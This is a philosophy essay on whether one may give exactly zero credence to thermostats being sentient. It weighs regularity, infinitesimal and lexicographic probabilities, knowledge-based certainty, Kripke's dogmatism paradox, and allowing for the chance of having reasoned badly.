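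An illusionist who is certain of her theory may give a credence of 0 to a thermostat's having private, irreducible experiences, but for the same reason she must give a credence of 0 to her own pain being an experience of that kind. She presumably still thinks her pain matters, so she needs another account of what pain is, probably in terms of what it does. Illusionism does not settle whether a set point and a switch could do any of what pain does.

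## Do the infinite cases that trouble regularity justify a zero here?

The best-known counterexamples to regularity are events that could clearly happen, however we define "possible", but for which every positive real probability seems too high. If it is rational to give those events a credence of 0, someone might hope that it is also rational to give 0 to thermostat sentience.

### A dart and an endless run of heads

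Suppose a dart thrown at a square board is as likely to land in one region as in any other region of the same area, and a vertical line divides the board in half. Easwaran works out the probability that the dart's exact centre lands on the line by drawing strips around it. A strip one tenth as wide as the board has a probability of 1/10, and since the line lies inside the strip, the line's probability can't be higher. A strip a millionth as wide lowers the limit to one in a million. The line's probability is therefore at most 1/n for every positive whole number n, and 0 is the only non-negative real number that low.

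Yet the dart could land on the line. The same reasoning gives every vertical line a probability of 0, and the dart has to land on one of them, so an event with probability 0 is bound to happen.

The other standard case is a fair coin tossed forever. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, which eventually falls below any positive real number. An endless run of heads must therefore have probability 0, although it seems as possible as any other endless sequence.

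Real darts have no exact centres, and nobody tosses a coin for ever, so Easwaran adds a case from physics. Measurements of a physical constant always leave some range of values open. For any n, a physicist might divide that range into n intervals that she considers equally likely, so she can't give any exact value a credence above 1/n.

### Probabilities below every fraction

In 1980 Skyrms and Lewis both proposed to save regularity by letting credences be infinitesimal. They relied on the hyperreal numbers, which the mathematician Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. We can show that such numbers make sense by listing every true statement about the real numbers that a standard logical language can express. We then add a new name, c, and statements that c is greater than 0 and, for every positive real number K, that c is less than K. Any finite selection from this list includes only finitely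 many values of K, so its statements are all true if c is a small enough positive real number. By the compactness theorem of logic, there is therefore a number system in which the whole list is true. It has the usual arithmetic, but c is positive and smaller than every positive real number. So are 2c and c², and 1/c is larger than every real number.

On this proposal, the line has an infinitesimal probability instead of 0. The probabilities of any finite number of such lines add up to far less than 1. The proposal gives up countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of a countably infinite union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities.

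In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals do not help with the coin. Suppose two fair coins each land once a second for ever, the first from second 1 and the second from second 2. Let A be the event that the first coin always lands heads, A* the event that it lands heads on every toss after its first, and B the event that the second coin always lands heads. A requires one more head than A*, so

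P(A) = ½ × P(A*).

A* and B are parallel runs of heads that start at the same moment, so they should be equally likely. B and A are runs of the same kind that differ only in when they start, so they should be equally likely too. Then P(A*) = P(B) = P(A), and therefore

P(A) = ½ × P(A).

Only 0 satisfies this equation, in the hyperreals as much as in the real numbers.

Ruth Weintraub replied that the two runs differ physically, because the later run has tosses at only some of the times when the earlier run does. Parker (2021), in *Weintraub's Response to Williamson's Coin Flip Argument*, traces the dispute to Williamson's apparent assumption that chances depend only on intrinsic, qualitative circumstances. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, holds that Williamson's argument is mistaken and that a corrected version counts against a basic property of shifts along the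 sequence of tosses, not regularity.

Parker's dartboard example in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* needs only one throw. We paint a line from the centre of a round board to its rightmost point, then another line one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and continue in one-radian steps without end. A full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational, so no two lines coincide. If we rotate the whole pattern by one radian, each line moves to where the next one was, which leaves the original pattern without its first line. Regularity gives that missing line a positive probability, so the dart must be more likely to hit the original pattern than the rotated one, even if the board is perfectly symmetrical and the throw is blind.

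Parker shows, with a similar construction along a straight line, that regular probabilities must sometimes differ between a set of points and a shifted copy that doesn't overlap it. So a defender of regularity can't explain every such difference by saying that a pattern with a missing line is less likely. Parker concludes that anyone who believes physical chances are regular must accept either that the laws of physics vary across space and time, that they don't determine chances, or that events like these have no chances.

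One could give up symmetry instead. *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability* (2025) rejects the principle that two regions of a sphere are equally probable whenever one is a rotation of the other, partly because of what the principle implies about decisions. The paper's doubts mainly concern non-measurable regions, which are too irregular to have an area. Parker's pattern does have an area, which is 0, so those doubts are less help to a defender of regularity in the dartboard case.

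### Zero without impossibility

Easwaran thinks both sides expect numerical credences to represent too much. He calls it the "numerical fallacy" to assume that whenever someone finds one thing more likely than another, she must assign them different numbers. A model of her opinions also includes the set of possibilities she leaves open and her conditional credences. She may give credence 0 both to the dart's hitting the line and to a contradiction, but the dart hits the line in some of the possibilities she leaves open, while the contradiction is true in none. Her credence that the dart hits the line, given that one or the other is true, is also 1. She can therefore be more confident that the dart hits the line than that the contradiction is true, without using infinitesimals.

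He also objects that hyperreals introduce distinctions where there are none. In the coin example, B seems neither more nor less likely than either A or A*. If A* has a higher hyperreal probability than A, B's probability can't equal both.

It is equally unclear which infinitesimal to choose. In *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*, Pruss describes two ways of picking a random angle. One is to spin a fair pointer and report where it stops. The other is to spin it, double the angle, and subtract a full turn if necessary. Both look uniform, but the second procedure reports 40 degrees if the pointer stops at either 20 or 200, so each exact angle is twice as likely as under the first. The idea of a fair spinner therefore doesn't determine which infinitesimal is correct.

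*Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong 2023) raises a problem for Easwaran's alternative. In its example, a number is drawn fairly from 0 to 1. One interval runs from 0.8 to 0.9 and includes both endpoints, while a second runs from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves out only 0.2. If the second interval included 0.2, the two would be equally likely. Since 0.2 might come up, leaving it out should make the second interval slightly less likely. But a person with real-valued credences gives each interval 0.1, neither interval contains the other, and if she supposes that the number falls in one of them, she gives each a half. Easwaran's suggested comparisons therefore do not rank the second interval lower.

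Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, generalises the problem and proves that four claims, each with some appeal, cannot all be true:

1. Rational credences are real numbers.
2. A rational person is more confident in one event than in another just when suitable relations hold between the sets of outcomes, or between her credences (conditional or unconditional).
3. If her credence in one event is higher than her credence in another, on the supposition that at least one of them happens, then she is more confident in the first.
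4. There are two particular, different ways of ranking the events in a lottery over the natural numbers, and a rational person could hold either.

A believer in infinitesimals can reject the first claim. Someone who keeps real-valued credences has to reject something else, perhaps the second claim, and accept that the ranking contains information that the numbers and sets don't supply. Pruss reaches a similar conclusion by a different proof. He thinks none of the four usual models of probability is fully satisfactory, because three leave out real information and the hyperreal model includes spurious information.

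### Thermostats are not a point on a dartboard

The line gets probability zero because infinitely many other lines are equally likely. If every vertical line had a probability of one in a million, any 1,000,001 of them would together have a probability above 1. The same problem arises for any positive real number, and symmetry rules out favouring some lines over others. The hypothesis that some thermostat is sentient has only one alternative, that none is. Credences of 0.000001 and 0.999999 add up to 1 and break no symmetry. Thong's theorem doesn't apply to them either, because it concerns the ranking of events in a lottery with infinitely many tickets.

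The infinite cases still do some damage to the case against a zero. They undermine the general step from "this is possible" to "this deserves a positive credence", so nobody can defend a positive credence for thermostats simply by showing that their sentience is possible. They also expose a gap in the argument from the strength of evidence. A person who is certain that the dart will miss the line has no incontrovertible evidence that it will, but she has a proof that every credence below 1 is too low. The argument therefore needs an exception for cases in which such a proof exists. For thermostats there is no such proof. Nobody has shown that a credence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in their insentience is too low. (The difficulty Greco raises for regularity, that only a logically omniscient thinker could satisfy it, does not involve infinity at all.)

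The number of kinds of lifeless object puts no upper limit on credence in thermostat sentience, because more than one kind could be sentient. If Chalmers's unrestricted law were true, for example, thermostats would have experiences along with a great many other things. "Thermostats are sentient" and "door hinges are sentient" can both be true, so their credences don't have to share a total of 1. The reasoning from infinite lotteries applies only to the much narrower hypothesis that thermostats are the only sentient lifeless objects. There are endlessly many kinds of lifeless object, and if "only thermostats" is no more plausible than "only door hinges" or "only paperclips", its credence has to be below 1/n for every n.

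### Infinitely many laws

A more serious attempt starts from the laws that might connect matter with experience, of which there seem to be infinitely many. If each law has a credence of 0, including each one that would make thermostats sentient, then thermostat sentience may seem to have a credence of 0 too.

The dartboard shows why this doesn't follow. Every vertical line on the left half of the board has a probability of 0, but the left half has a probability of one half. Suppose, with invented figures, that a device has experiences if it scores above some threshold on a scale of organisation from 0 to 1,000, that a thermostat scores 2, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. The probability that the threshold is exactly 1.7 is 0, as it is for every other exact value. The probability that it lies below 2 is 2/1,000. If someone gives a credence of 0.001 to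 there being a threshold law of this kind, and 0.01 to a thermostat's experiences feeling good or bad if it has any, her credence in thermostat sentience is at least

0.001 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00000002.

That is 20 times the break-even credence of one in a billion for 10¹² devices, even though she gives 0 to each exact law.

This works because there are uncountably many positions for the threshold, and the standard axioms do not require probabilities to add up across an uncountable collection. One objection is that any law a person could state is a finite sentence, and there are only countably many of those. Under countable additivity, if every law on a countable list had probability 0, the whole list would too. But if the true law is on the list, the list must have probability 1, so she cannot give 0 to every law. She has to favour some laws over others, for example by giving 1/2 to the first,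 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on. If she then gives 0 to exactly those laws that allow sentient thermostats, she is not doing so because the infinite number of laws requires it.

Some philosophers would keep equal treatment and drop countable additivity. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* recounts that de Finetti thought a fair lottery over a countably infinite set made sense, though the standard objection is that it violates this axiom. In such a lottery over the natural numbers, each ticket can have probability 0 while the even numbers together have probability one half. So on this view too, giving each law a credence of zero doesn't settle the credence that at least one of them holds.

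The threshold example suggests a way to reach 0, but it relies on spreading credence evenly over the scale, which nobody has to do. Chalmers's unrestricted law resembles a threshold at the bottom of the scale, and an even spread gives 0 to any single point. If thermostats were sentient only under that law, they would get 0 as well. But credence can sensibly be uneven. Before anyone had measured how electrical attraction weakens with distance, a physicist could reasonably have given substantial credence to an exponent of exactly 2, because an inverse-square law is simple, and spread the rest over other values. A law without a threshold is also simple. Someone may still find it incredible, but that reason for doubting it doesn't depend on its being one point among infinitely many.

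### An infinitesimal credence in thermostat sentience

Even if the infinite cases don't justify a zero, the numbers that philosophers brought in to deal with them might offer a compromise. Suppose someone's credence in thermostat sentience is an infinitesimal, ε. It is greater than 0, so it satisfies regularity. With 10²⁴ devices, and w = 10⁻³ as before, the expected stake is

10²⁴ × 10⁻³ × ε = 10²¹ × ε.

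If that product were as large as some positive real number r, then ε would be at least r ÷ 10²¹, which is itself a positive real number. But ε is smaller than all of those. So the expected stake of 10²⁴ thermostats is less than a billionth of one human stake, and less than any other fraction one cares to name. The same holds for every finite number of devices with finite stakes, and swamping cannot begin. (Infinite numbers are different. With 1/ε devices, the expected stake is w, and with 1/ε² it is infinite.)

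An infinitesimal credence also handles the engineer's free precaution better than a credence of 0 does. It gives her an infinitesimal reason to spare the device a possible bad feeling, which is enough to decide the matter when the options are otherwise equal, but not enough to justify spending a penny.

Infinitesimal credences are harder to use when two of them must be compared. Suppose the engineer can spare either a thermostat or a computer chip a possible bad feeling, and gives each an infinitesimal credence of sentience. Her choice then depends on which infinitesimal is larger, and by how much. Thong, in *Underdetermination of Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that calculating expected utility requires choosing a value, though nothing about the lottery singles one out, and argues for giving up regularity and keeping real-valued probabilities. The engineer might have an opinion about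 whether chips or thermostats are more likely to feel, but it is hard to see what reason she could have to think chips are 40 times as likely rather than infinitely more likely.

### What evidence could move it?

Ordinary updating can change an infinitesimal credence, unlike a credence of 0, but the credence stays infinitesimal. Four independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10⁴, were enough to make a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ high, but they raise an infinitesimal credence ε only to roughly 10¹⁶ × ε, which is still below every positive real number. A billion such findings wouldn't change this, because any finite multiple of an infinitesimal is infinitesimal.

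Easwaran argues that Lewis's complaint about stubbornness also applies to defenders of infinitesimals, because someone who starts with an infinitesimal credence in sentient thermostats will never come to believe in them on any evidence that had a positive real probability beforehand.

The exception is evidence that is itself infinitesimally probable if thermostats feel nothing. Let δ be the probability of the evidence on that supposition, and suppose that the evidence is certain to appear if thermostats are sentient. Then the new credence in sentience is

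ε ÷ (ε + (1 − ε) × δ).

| Probability of the evidence if thermostats feel nothing (δ) | New credence in thermostat sentience |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁰⁰ × ε, still infinitesimal |
| √ε | about √ε, still infinitesimal |
| 1,000 × ε | about 1 in 1,001 |
| ε | about one half |
| ε² | infinitesimally close to 1 |

As the second row shows, it isn't enough for δ to be infinitesimal. It must be no more than a finite multiple of ε.

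Evidence about thermostats is very unlikely to meet this condition, because experiments always have some real chance of a shared flaw. Even a one-in-a-billion chance is enormous compared with ε.

For the dart, this resistance to evidence is reasonable. If the board is a metre wide and a measurement places the dart within a millimetre-wide strip around the central line, the odds that it is exactly on the line go up about a thousandfold. But infinitely many other lines run through the same strip, so the probability ought to remain infinitesimal. Only an infinitely precise measurement could justify believing that the dart had hit that line, and Easwaran says it is not stubborn to withhold belief when nobody could ever learn the evidence needed. With thermostats, there aren't infinitely many equally good alternatives left after each finding. If a long series of experiments favoured a theory on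 which thermostats are sentient over every theory on which they aren't, someone whose credence in their sentience was still infinitesimal would not have this excuse.

### Could anyone have such a credence?

Easwaran doubts that any physical being has a hyperreal credence in an ordinary proposition, meaning one that doesn't mention hyperreals or similar mathematics. He assumes that a person's credences depend on the physical facts, that real numbers suffice to describe those facts, and that the dependence is simple enough for ordinary set theory to prove it exists. Without the axiom of choice, set theory can't prove that any function from real numbers to non-standard hyperreals exists. On these assumptions, then, nothing in a person's brain or surroundings could make her credence one particular infinitesimal. Easwaran allows that his assumptions about physics and the mind might be wrong, but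 thinks a rule of epistemology is a poor reason to reject them.

She could get much the same effect with ordinary numbers by using lexicographic probabilities, which are a ranked sequence of probability functions. The first function might give thermostat sentience a probability of 0 and the second 0.3. In one natural decision rule, she compares her options by the first function and uses the second only to break ties, so concern for thermostats never outweighs concern for a person but can still settle a choice between two otherwise equally good settings. When she learns something, she discards every function that gave it a probability of 0 and conditionalizes the rest. The second function therefore moves to the front only if she learns something that the first had ruled out. Easwaran thinks it is mostly a matter of terminology whether her credence in thermostat sentience under this system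 is infinitesimal or 0.

In either form, this attitude needs almost as much support as a zero. Her credence in sentience can't be less than her credence in Chalmers's unrestricted law multiplied by the probability that thermostats are sentient if the law is true. If she gives the law a credence of 0.01, the second probability must be infinitesimal. She must then be more confident that a thermostat's experiences would be neutral than she could be that a fair coin won't land heads a trillion times in a row. She can calculate the coin's probability, but for the thermostat she has only the considerations that made a low figure reasonable, such as the neutral character of many human experiences, and these don't justify nearly that much confidence.

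## May we simply be certain that thermostats feel nothing?

Most people who dismiss thermostat sentience would say that thermostats obviously feel nothing, and that being certain of this means having a credence of 0 in thermostat sentience, not an infinitesimal one. Someone could defend that certainty as a starting assumption, giving thermostat sentience a prior of 0 before she looks at any evidence. Or she could claim to know that thermostats feel nothing, and argue that whatever she knows to be false has a probability of 0 for her. These defences have different weaknesses, because a prior of 0 is permanent for anyone who conditionalizes, whereas people can lose knowledge.

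### A prior that leaves it out

Some effective altruists recommend "dogmatic" priors as an answer to Pascal's mugging. They think the victim may obviously keep his wallet, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any rule for ranking gambles must either favour tiny chances of enormous payoffs, reject some obviously good gambles, or rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. To avoid accepting any of these, the victim can adopt a prior on which a scenario becomes less probable in proportion to how much his action would achieve in it, with probability 0 for any scenario where he could have an infinite effect. A bigger promise from the mugger then doesn't make it more worthwhile to pay him.

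A penalty like this makes a person's credence in thermostat sentience depend on how many thermostats there are. To keep N devices from outweighing one human being, her credence must be no higher than the break-even figure, 1/(N × w). If the number of devices doubled, this maximum would halve, and if the number fell, it would rise again. But the number of thermostats has nothing to do with whether a given thermostat feels anything. Someone who wants a dogmatic prior about thermostats does better to choose 0, which at least doesn't change with the number of devices.

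Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tries to base a sceptical prior on experience. Someone who finds that her past actions mostly had modest effects might expect the value of her next action to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability of an effect more than 10 standard deviations above the mean is then about 10⁻²³, and for 1,000 standard deviations it is below 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, so she can ignore the mugger.

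She can't get a zero for thermostats this way, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every range of values. Her experience is also the wrong kind of evidence, because when she judged that her past actions had modest effects, she counted those on her family and neighbours but assumed there were none on thermostats. A prior this narrow would also have misled people whose actions mattered enormously. In 1796, Edward Jenner had never done anything comparable to saving hundreds of millions of lives, but vaccination went on to save that many.

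### Occam's razor and the order of reasoning

The obvious objection to a dogmatic prior is that it is motivated reasoning. A person should work out what to believe before deciding what to do, but here she seems to choose a belief because she dislikes the decisions that other beliefs would lead to.

Defenders reply that everyone does something similar. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If someone began by treating all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tosses as equally likely, the two that remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, are still equally likely, so she has learned nothing about the next toss. To learn from experience, she has to start by favouring some sequences over others, and people generally favour those that follow simple rules, which is a version of Occam's razor. Justifying this preference by saying that simple rules have worked well so far would be circular.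 The defenders argue that if people may adopt Occam's razor because they can't manage without it, they may also adopt a prior that spares them absurd gambles.

I think the analogy supports less than this, because evidence can overrule Occam's razor. Astronomers once preferred circular orbits to elliptical ones, and observation changed their minds, but a prior of 0 prevents such a change. Usefulness is also a loose standard for choosing priors, since someone could favour simple laws in all but one chosen case and still learn nearly everything that others do. And simplicity doesn't clearly favour dismissing thermostat sentience, because Chalmers's unrestricted law is simpler than the same law with an exception for thermostats.

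Another defence of dogmatic priors treats probabilities as descriptions of choices. Savage derived probabilities from choices in roughly this way: someone treats A as more probable than B when she would rather win a prize if A is true than win the same prize if B is true. On this interpretation, a probability of 0 for thermostat sentience only describes how she will choose, and she need not claim to be certain of anything. This answers the charge that she let a decision dictate a belief, because the 0 no longer represents a belief, but it leaves open whether her credence may be 0.

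The charge of motivated reasoning is weaker for thermostats than for muggers. Most people thought that thermostats feel nothing long before they heard of any swamping calculation, and would think so even if there were only one thermostat in the world, so the calculation doesn't motivate their low credence. Moving from a tiny credence to exactly 0 is more suspicious, because it makes hardly any practical difference unless there are a great many devices.

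A dogmatic prior is hardest to defend when the evidence against it becomes overwhelming. Critics of the dogmatic reply to Pascal's mugger imagine someone who wakes up in what looks like Heaven and is still there thousands of years later. If she started with a credence of 0 in an eternal afterlife, she must still be certain that it will end. Her defenders can say that no finite stretch of time distinguishes an eternal afterlife from a very long one, or that she should suspect she has gone mad.

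These replies don't transfer well to thermostats. Imagine people centuries from now can link their brains to other systems and feel what those systems feel. They test the link on each other and on dogs, and it is always right. Everyone who links to a thermostat in a cold room reports the same faint discomfort, and everyone who links to a door hinge reports nothing. No infinity makes this evidence inconclusive, and it isn't plausible that everyone has gone mad. People could reasonably wonder whether the link creates the discomfort instead of detecting it. But someone whose prior for thermostat sentience was 0 must remain certain that the thermostat isn't feeling the discomfort, even if every experiment designed to check this goes against her.

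### Certainty that comes from knowledge

A claim to know is less rigid. Williamson (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, equates a person's evidence with everything she knows. Evidential probability is probability given that evidence, so anything she knows has an evidential probability of 1. If she knows that thermostats feel nothing, the evidential probability that they feel something is 0, even if it was positive before she knew.

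People can come to know things that their earlier evidence left open. In *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, Williamson discusses someone who sees light coming through the curtains. Suppose the light makes it 0.9 probable that the sun has risen, and she concludes that it has. If she is right and circumstances are favourable (for example, the light isn't from a floodlight in the garden), she knows that the sun has risen, and the probability of this on her evidence rises from 0.9 to 1. Similarly, someone who thinks about a thermostat's coil and magnet might go from finding its sentience very improbable to knowing that it feels nothing.

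She can also lose this knowledge. Williamson imagines putting one red ball and one black ball into an empty bag, then drawing a ball 10,000 times and putting it back each time. He knows there is a black ball in the bag because he saw it go in. Given this, the probability that every draw is red is 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is tiny but not 0. If every draw were red, he would suspect that he had been confused about the colours, and would no longer know that there was a black ball. The probability that there was one would then fall below 1, which cannot happen through conditionalization alone. Williamson makes it possible by calculating each probability afresh from a fixed initial distribution and whatever the person knows at the time.

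Suppose the initial distribution gives thermostat sentience a probability of 10⁻⁶. Two independent findings then come in, each with a likelihood ratio of 10⁴, as in the earlier example.

| | Before the findings | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never becomes certain | 10⁻⁶ | about 1% | about 99% |
| Her prior is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She knows that thermostats feel nothing until the second finding | 0 | 0 | about 99% |

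Nobody can know a falsehood, so the findings in the last row must be misleading. The person who knows can change her mind, but only because her initial distribution gave sentience a positive probability. She therefore can't combine this defence with a dogmatic prior. Her probabilities also move strangely, since the first finding has no effect and the second takes her from 0 almost to certainty. She might instead have lost her knowledge after the first finding, and there is no formula for how much doubt is enough to remove it.

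### Hands and thermostats

Someone who claims to know that thermostats feel nothing would naturally follow G. E. Moore, who in a 1939 lecture held up his hands and offered them as proof that there are things outside our minds. Moore thought he was more certain of facts such as his having hands than of any premise a sceptic could use against them. Such a person might likewise say they are more certain that their thermostat feels nothing than of regularity, or of any other principle that implies they should doubt it.

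The sceptic wanted Moore to give up his claim to know that he had hands, and Moore reasonably suspected the sceptic's premises. Regularity requires much less of the householder. She can go on thinking that thermostats feel nothing, as long as she gives some credence, perhaps 10⁻¹⁵, to being wrong. That requirement isn't absurd enough to refute the principle. She can also be more certain of one thing than of another without being completely certain of either.

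Moore could see his hands, whereas the householder has to infer that her thermostat feels nothing. That difference isn't decisive, because people also infer that the sun has risen. But they have confirmed that inference on thousands of mornings by going outside. Nobody has checked a verdict about a thermostat in this way, and people have made serious mistakes about what can feel. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain.

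The householder may still know that her thermostat feels nothing. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson argues that a mind that never risked error would know far too little, and that people often cannot tell whether they know something. His example is a zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra. The visitor thinks he knows that he has seen a zebra, and he cannot see anything that would correct him. The householder is in the same position if Chalmers's unrestricted law is true. If the law is false, she may indeed know, but everything will seem the same to her. Williamson (2014) even argues that someone can know something when her own evidence makes it very improbable that she knows it.

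So the householder may know that thermostats feel nothing, provided that this is true and her way of judging is reliable enough. She can't establish either condition by feeling sure. Someone who disagrees with her has no reason to accept her credence of zero, and she has no independent way to check that she is entitled to it.

### A penny against torture

Even if someone knows that thermostats feel nothing, it doesn't follow that her credence in thermostat sentience should be 0. Williamson distinguishes evidential probability from credence. He says that someone whose credence in a claim is 1 should accept a bet that pays her a penny if the claim is true and has her tortured to death if it is false. He thinks few propositions pass this test, and that even complicated truths of logic fail it.

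Suppose an infallible referee offers the householder this bet on the claim that thermostats feel nothing. I expect many people who say they know the claim is true would decline. Some might distrust the referee, but most would probably admit to slight doubt. Those who doubt have a credence in thermostat sentience above 0, even if its evidential probability is 0.

She could insist on using evidential probabilities in the swamping calculation, which would make the expected stake 0 for any number of devices. But under the same method, the bet would be worth a penny and carry no risk, so anyone who uses that method to dismiss 10²⁴ thermostats should also accept the bet.

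Alternatively, she could hold that credences ought to match evidential probabilities, which would make her credence 0 after all. Sturgeon, in *When Epistemic Models Misfire*, explains why this is hard to accept. If her evidence includes the claim that there is a dog in front of her, this view requires her to be as certain of the dog as she is that everything is identical to itself. But she could be wrong about the dog, and a theory of rational credence ought to reflect that. Sturgeon sees some merit in the reply that the theory describes people whose sources of evidence are infallible, but nobody has an infallible source of information about what thermostats feel.

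In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) also separates credence from outright belief. In his example, Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. Her credence that it will land tails at least once is 1, but she cautiously declines to believe that it will. He adds that outright belief doesn't require a perfectionist standard of certainty. On this view, the householder can believe, and even know, that thermostats feel nothing while giving that claim a credence below 1.

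### Should she ignore evidence against what she knows?

A claim to knowledge also leads to a puzzle that Saul Kripke presented in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out his argument step by step. Applied to thermostats, it runs as follows:

1. The householder knows that thermostats feel nothing.
2. She also knows that, if thermostats feel nothing, any evidence that they feel something is misleading.
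3. She therefore knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. Above all, she wants to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. So she should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence her.

Kripke didn't think dogmatism was a rational attitude towards what we know, but it is hard to say where the argument for it goes wrong. Dogmatism is a resolution about how to treat evidence, not a credence of 0, and a person can have either without the other. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* gives the example of Bill, who has to jump from the 13th floor of a burning building. He isn't certain that he has the nerve, but he needs to believe it, so he refuses to think about his fear of heights.

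The best-known reply is the philosopher Gilbert Harman's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates the problem with a parked car. Suppose I know that my car is in the car park, and a reliable colleague says he saw a car just like it being towed away. By this argument, I should dismiss his report as misleading. Harman answers that hearing the report can destroy my knowledge of where my car is, and then I no longer know that the report is misleading. Williamson treats the 10,000 red draws in the same way. The householder may know today that any future evidence of thermostat sentience would be misleading, but if strong evidence turned up, she would probably stop knowing this and would have to take the evidence seriously.

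Kripke objected that he was talking about a resolution made in advance. While the householder still knows that thermostats feel nothing, she can cancel her subscription to the consciousness journals so that the evidence that would destroy her knowledge never reaches her. Bob Beddor replies that such a plan is irrational. His argument draws on I. J. Good's proof that collecting evidence is beneficial on average when it takes no time or resources. But the proof assumes that the inquirer will conditionalize on what she finds, and conditionalizing never removes a certainty. The householder expects to give up a certainty if the evidence is strong, which she now considers a mistake, so Good's result doesn't clearly apply to her.

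*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts the conclusion, arguing that someone who cares only about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones can rationally ignore evidence against what she knows. The paper distinguishes two senses of "should". If the cup in front of a dying woman contains a cure, she should in one sense drink it, even if she has no idea what it contains. Likewise, if thermostats feel nothing, the householder should in that sense ignore evidence that they do. But to follow this advice, she has to know that she knows they feel nothing, and the painted mule example shows how easily someone can be wrong about what she knows.

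Harman's reply also does not deal with weaker evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who knows that a coin is fair and sees it land heads 20 times in a row. The run may not be enough to destroy her knowledge, but ignoring it seems dogmatic. The householder is in the same position after the first finding in the table. If she discards every weak finding as misleading, the findings may never add up to a reason for doubt. Rachel Fraser raises a similar worry about the physicist Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron with tiny charged droplets and left out many that gave awkward values. The omissions made his published result look more precise, and that result helped him win a Nobel Prize. Millikan could at least compare the bad droplets with plenty of good ones, whereas the householder has no measurements of what thermostats feel.

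### Other minds

Sebo rejects a probability of 0 because of the problem of other minds. He can directly access only his own mind, so he can't directly confirm or rule out that anything else is conscious. Some theories of consciousness imply that only some animals are conscious, while panpsychist theories imply that microbes are as well. He thinks everyone should keep an open mind until there is much more progress. His examples are insects, microbes and AI systems, but his reasons apply equally to thermostats.

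A lack of direct access doesn't by itself rule out certainty. Nobody has direct access to the Battle of Waterloo, but people know that it happened. If certainty about minds required direct access, I couldn't be certain that my sister had ever felt pain. Some philosophers would accept that conclusion, but it is a surprising one to accept in order to keep an open mind about microbes.

But the householder's sister has a brain like hers, and she winces and complains when she burns her hand. A thermostat shows none of these signs, but their absence proves that it feels nothing only if feeling requires something that produces them, and the theories disagree about whether it does. This disagreement supports Sebo's conclusion more than the privacy of minds does, because it gives the householder a specific reason to doubt her inference about the thermostat, and she has no comparable reason to doubt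 that her sister feels pain.

### The chance of having reasoned badly

A more general argument limits how confident anyone should be on the basis of their own reasoning. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody relying only on that model should be so confident, because programmers make mistakes that ruin a model more often than once in a billion. A person's own probability should allow for mistakes in the argument, so it can differ from the probability given inside the argument.

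Suppose the householder has an argument that the probability of thermostat sentience is 10⁻²⁰. She is 99% confident that the argument is sound, and if it isn't, her credence in thermostat sentience would be 10⁻³. Her credence should then be

0.99 × 10⁻²⁰ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

Almost all of this comes from the second term. With the earlier 10¹² devices, the expected stake is 10,000 human stakes. The second term would be the same even if the argument's conclusion were that the probability is exactly 0. Her credence would fall to the break-even figure of 10⁻⁹ only if the chance of a mistake were no more than one in a million. Philosophers rarely have that much reason to trust an argument about consciousness.

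She might try to add further arguments. If she had three, each with a 1% chance of a mistake, and all three had to fail before her credence rose to 10⁻³, it would come to

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

This assumes that the arguments fail independently. Arguments from the lack of nerves, reports and flexible behaviour all assume that feeling requires something animals have and thermostats don't. If that assumption is wrong, they could all fail together.

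The weak point in the calculation is the figure of 10⁻³ for her credence if the argument fails. If that figure were 10⁻⁹, the answer would be about 10⁻¹¹, and she could ignore the devices. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes a similar exception for lotteries. Someone with one ticket in a billion doesn't need to raise his estimate in case he has misunderstood the lottery, because a mistake is just as likely to favour any other ticket. His low estimate came from the number of tickets, not from an argument against his own. Thermostat sentience has no such set of equally likely rivals, so the householder needs some other reason for a very low fallback figure. If that reason is a further argument, she has to allow for mistakes in it too.

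A follower of Williamson can object that if she knows her argument is sound, the evidential probability of a mistake is 0. That is correct, but we still have to ask whether she knows that the argument is sound. The objection also concerns evidential probability, so it doesn't follow that she should be certain enough to take the torture bet.

### The strict atheist

The closest precedent for zero credence in thermostat sentience comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that people should bet on God because the reward is infinite if God exists. Any positive real credence in God, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value. A strict atheist has a credence of 0, so only the finite gains and losses of a world without God matter to her, and Hájek agrees that the wager gives her no reason to bet on God. Most atheists are less strict. Even Richard Dawkins called a chapter of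 *The God Delusion* "Why there almost certainly is no God".

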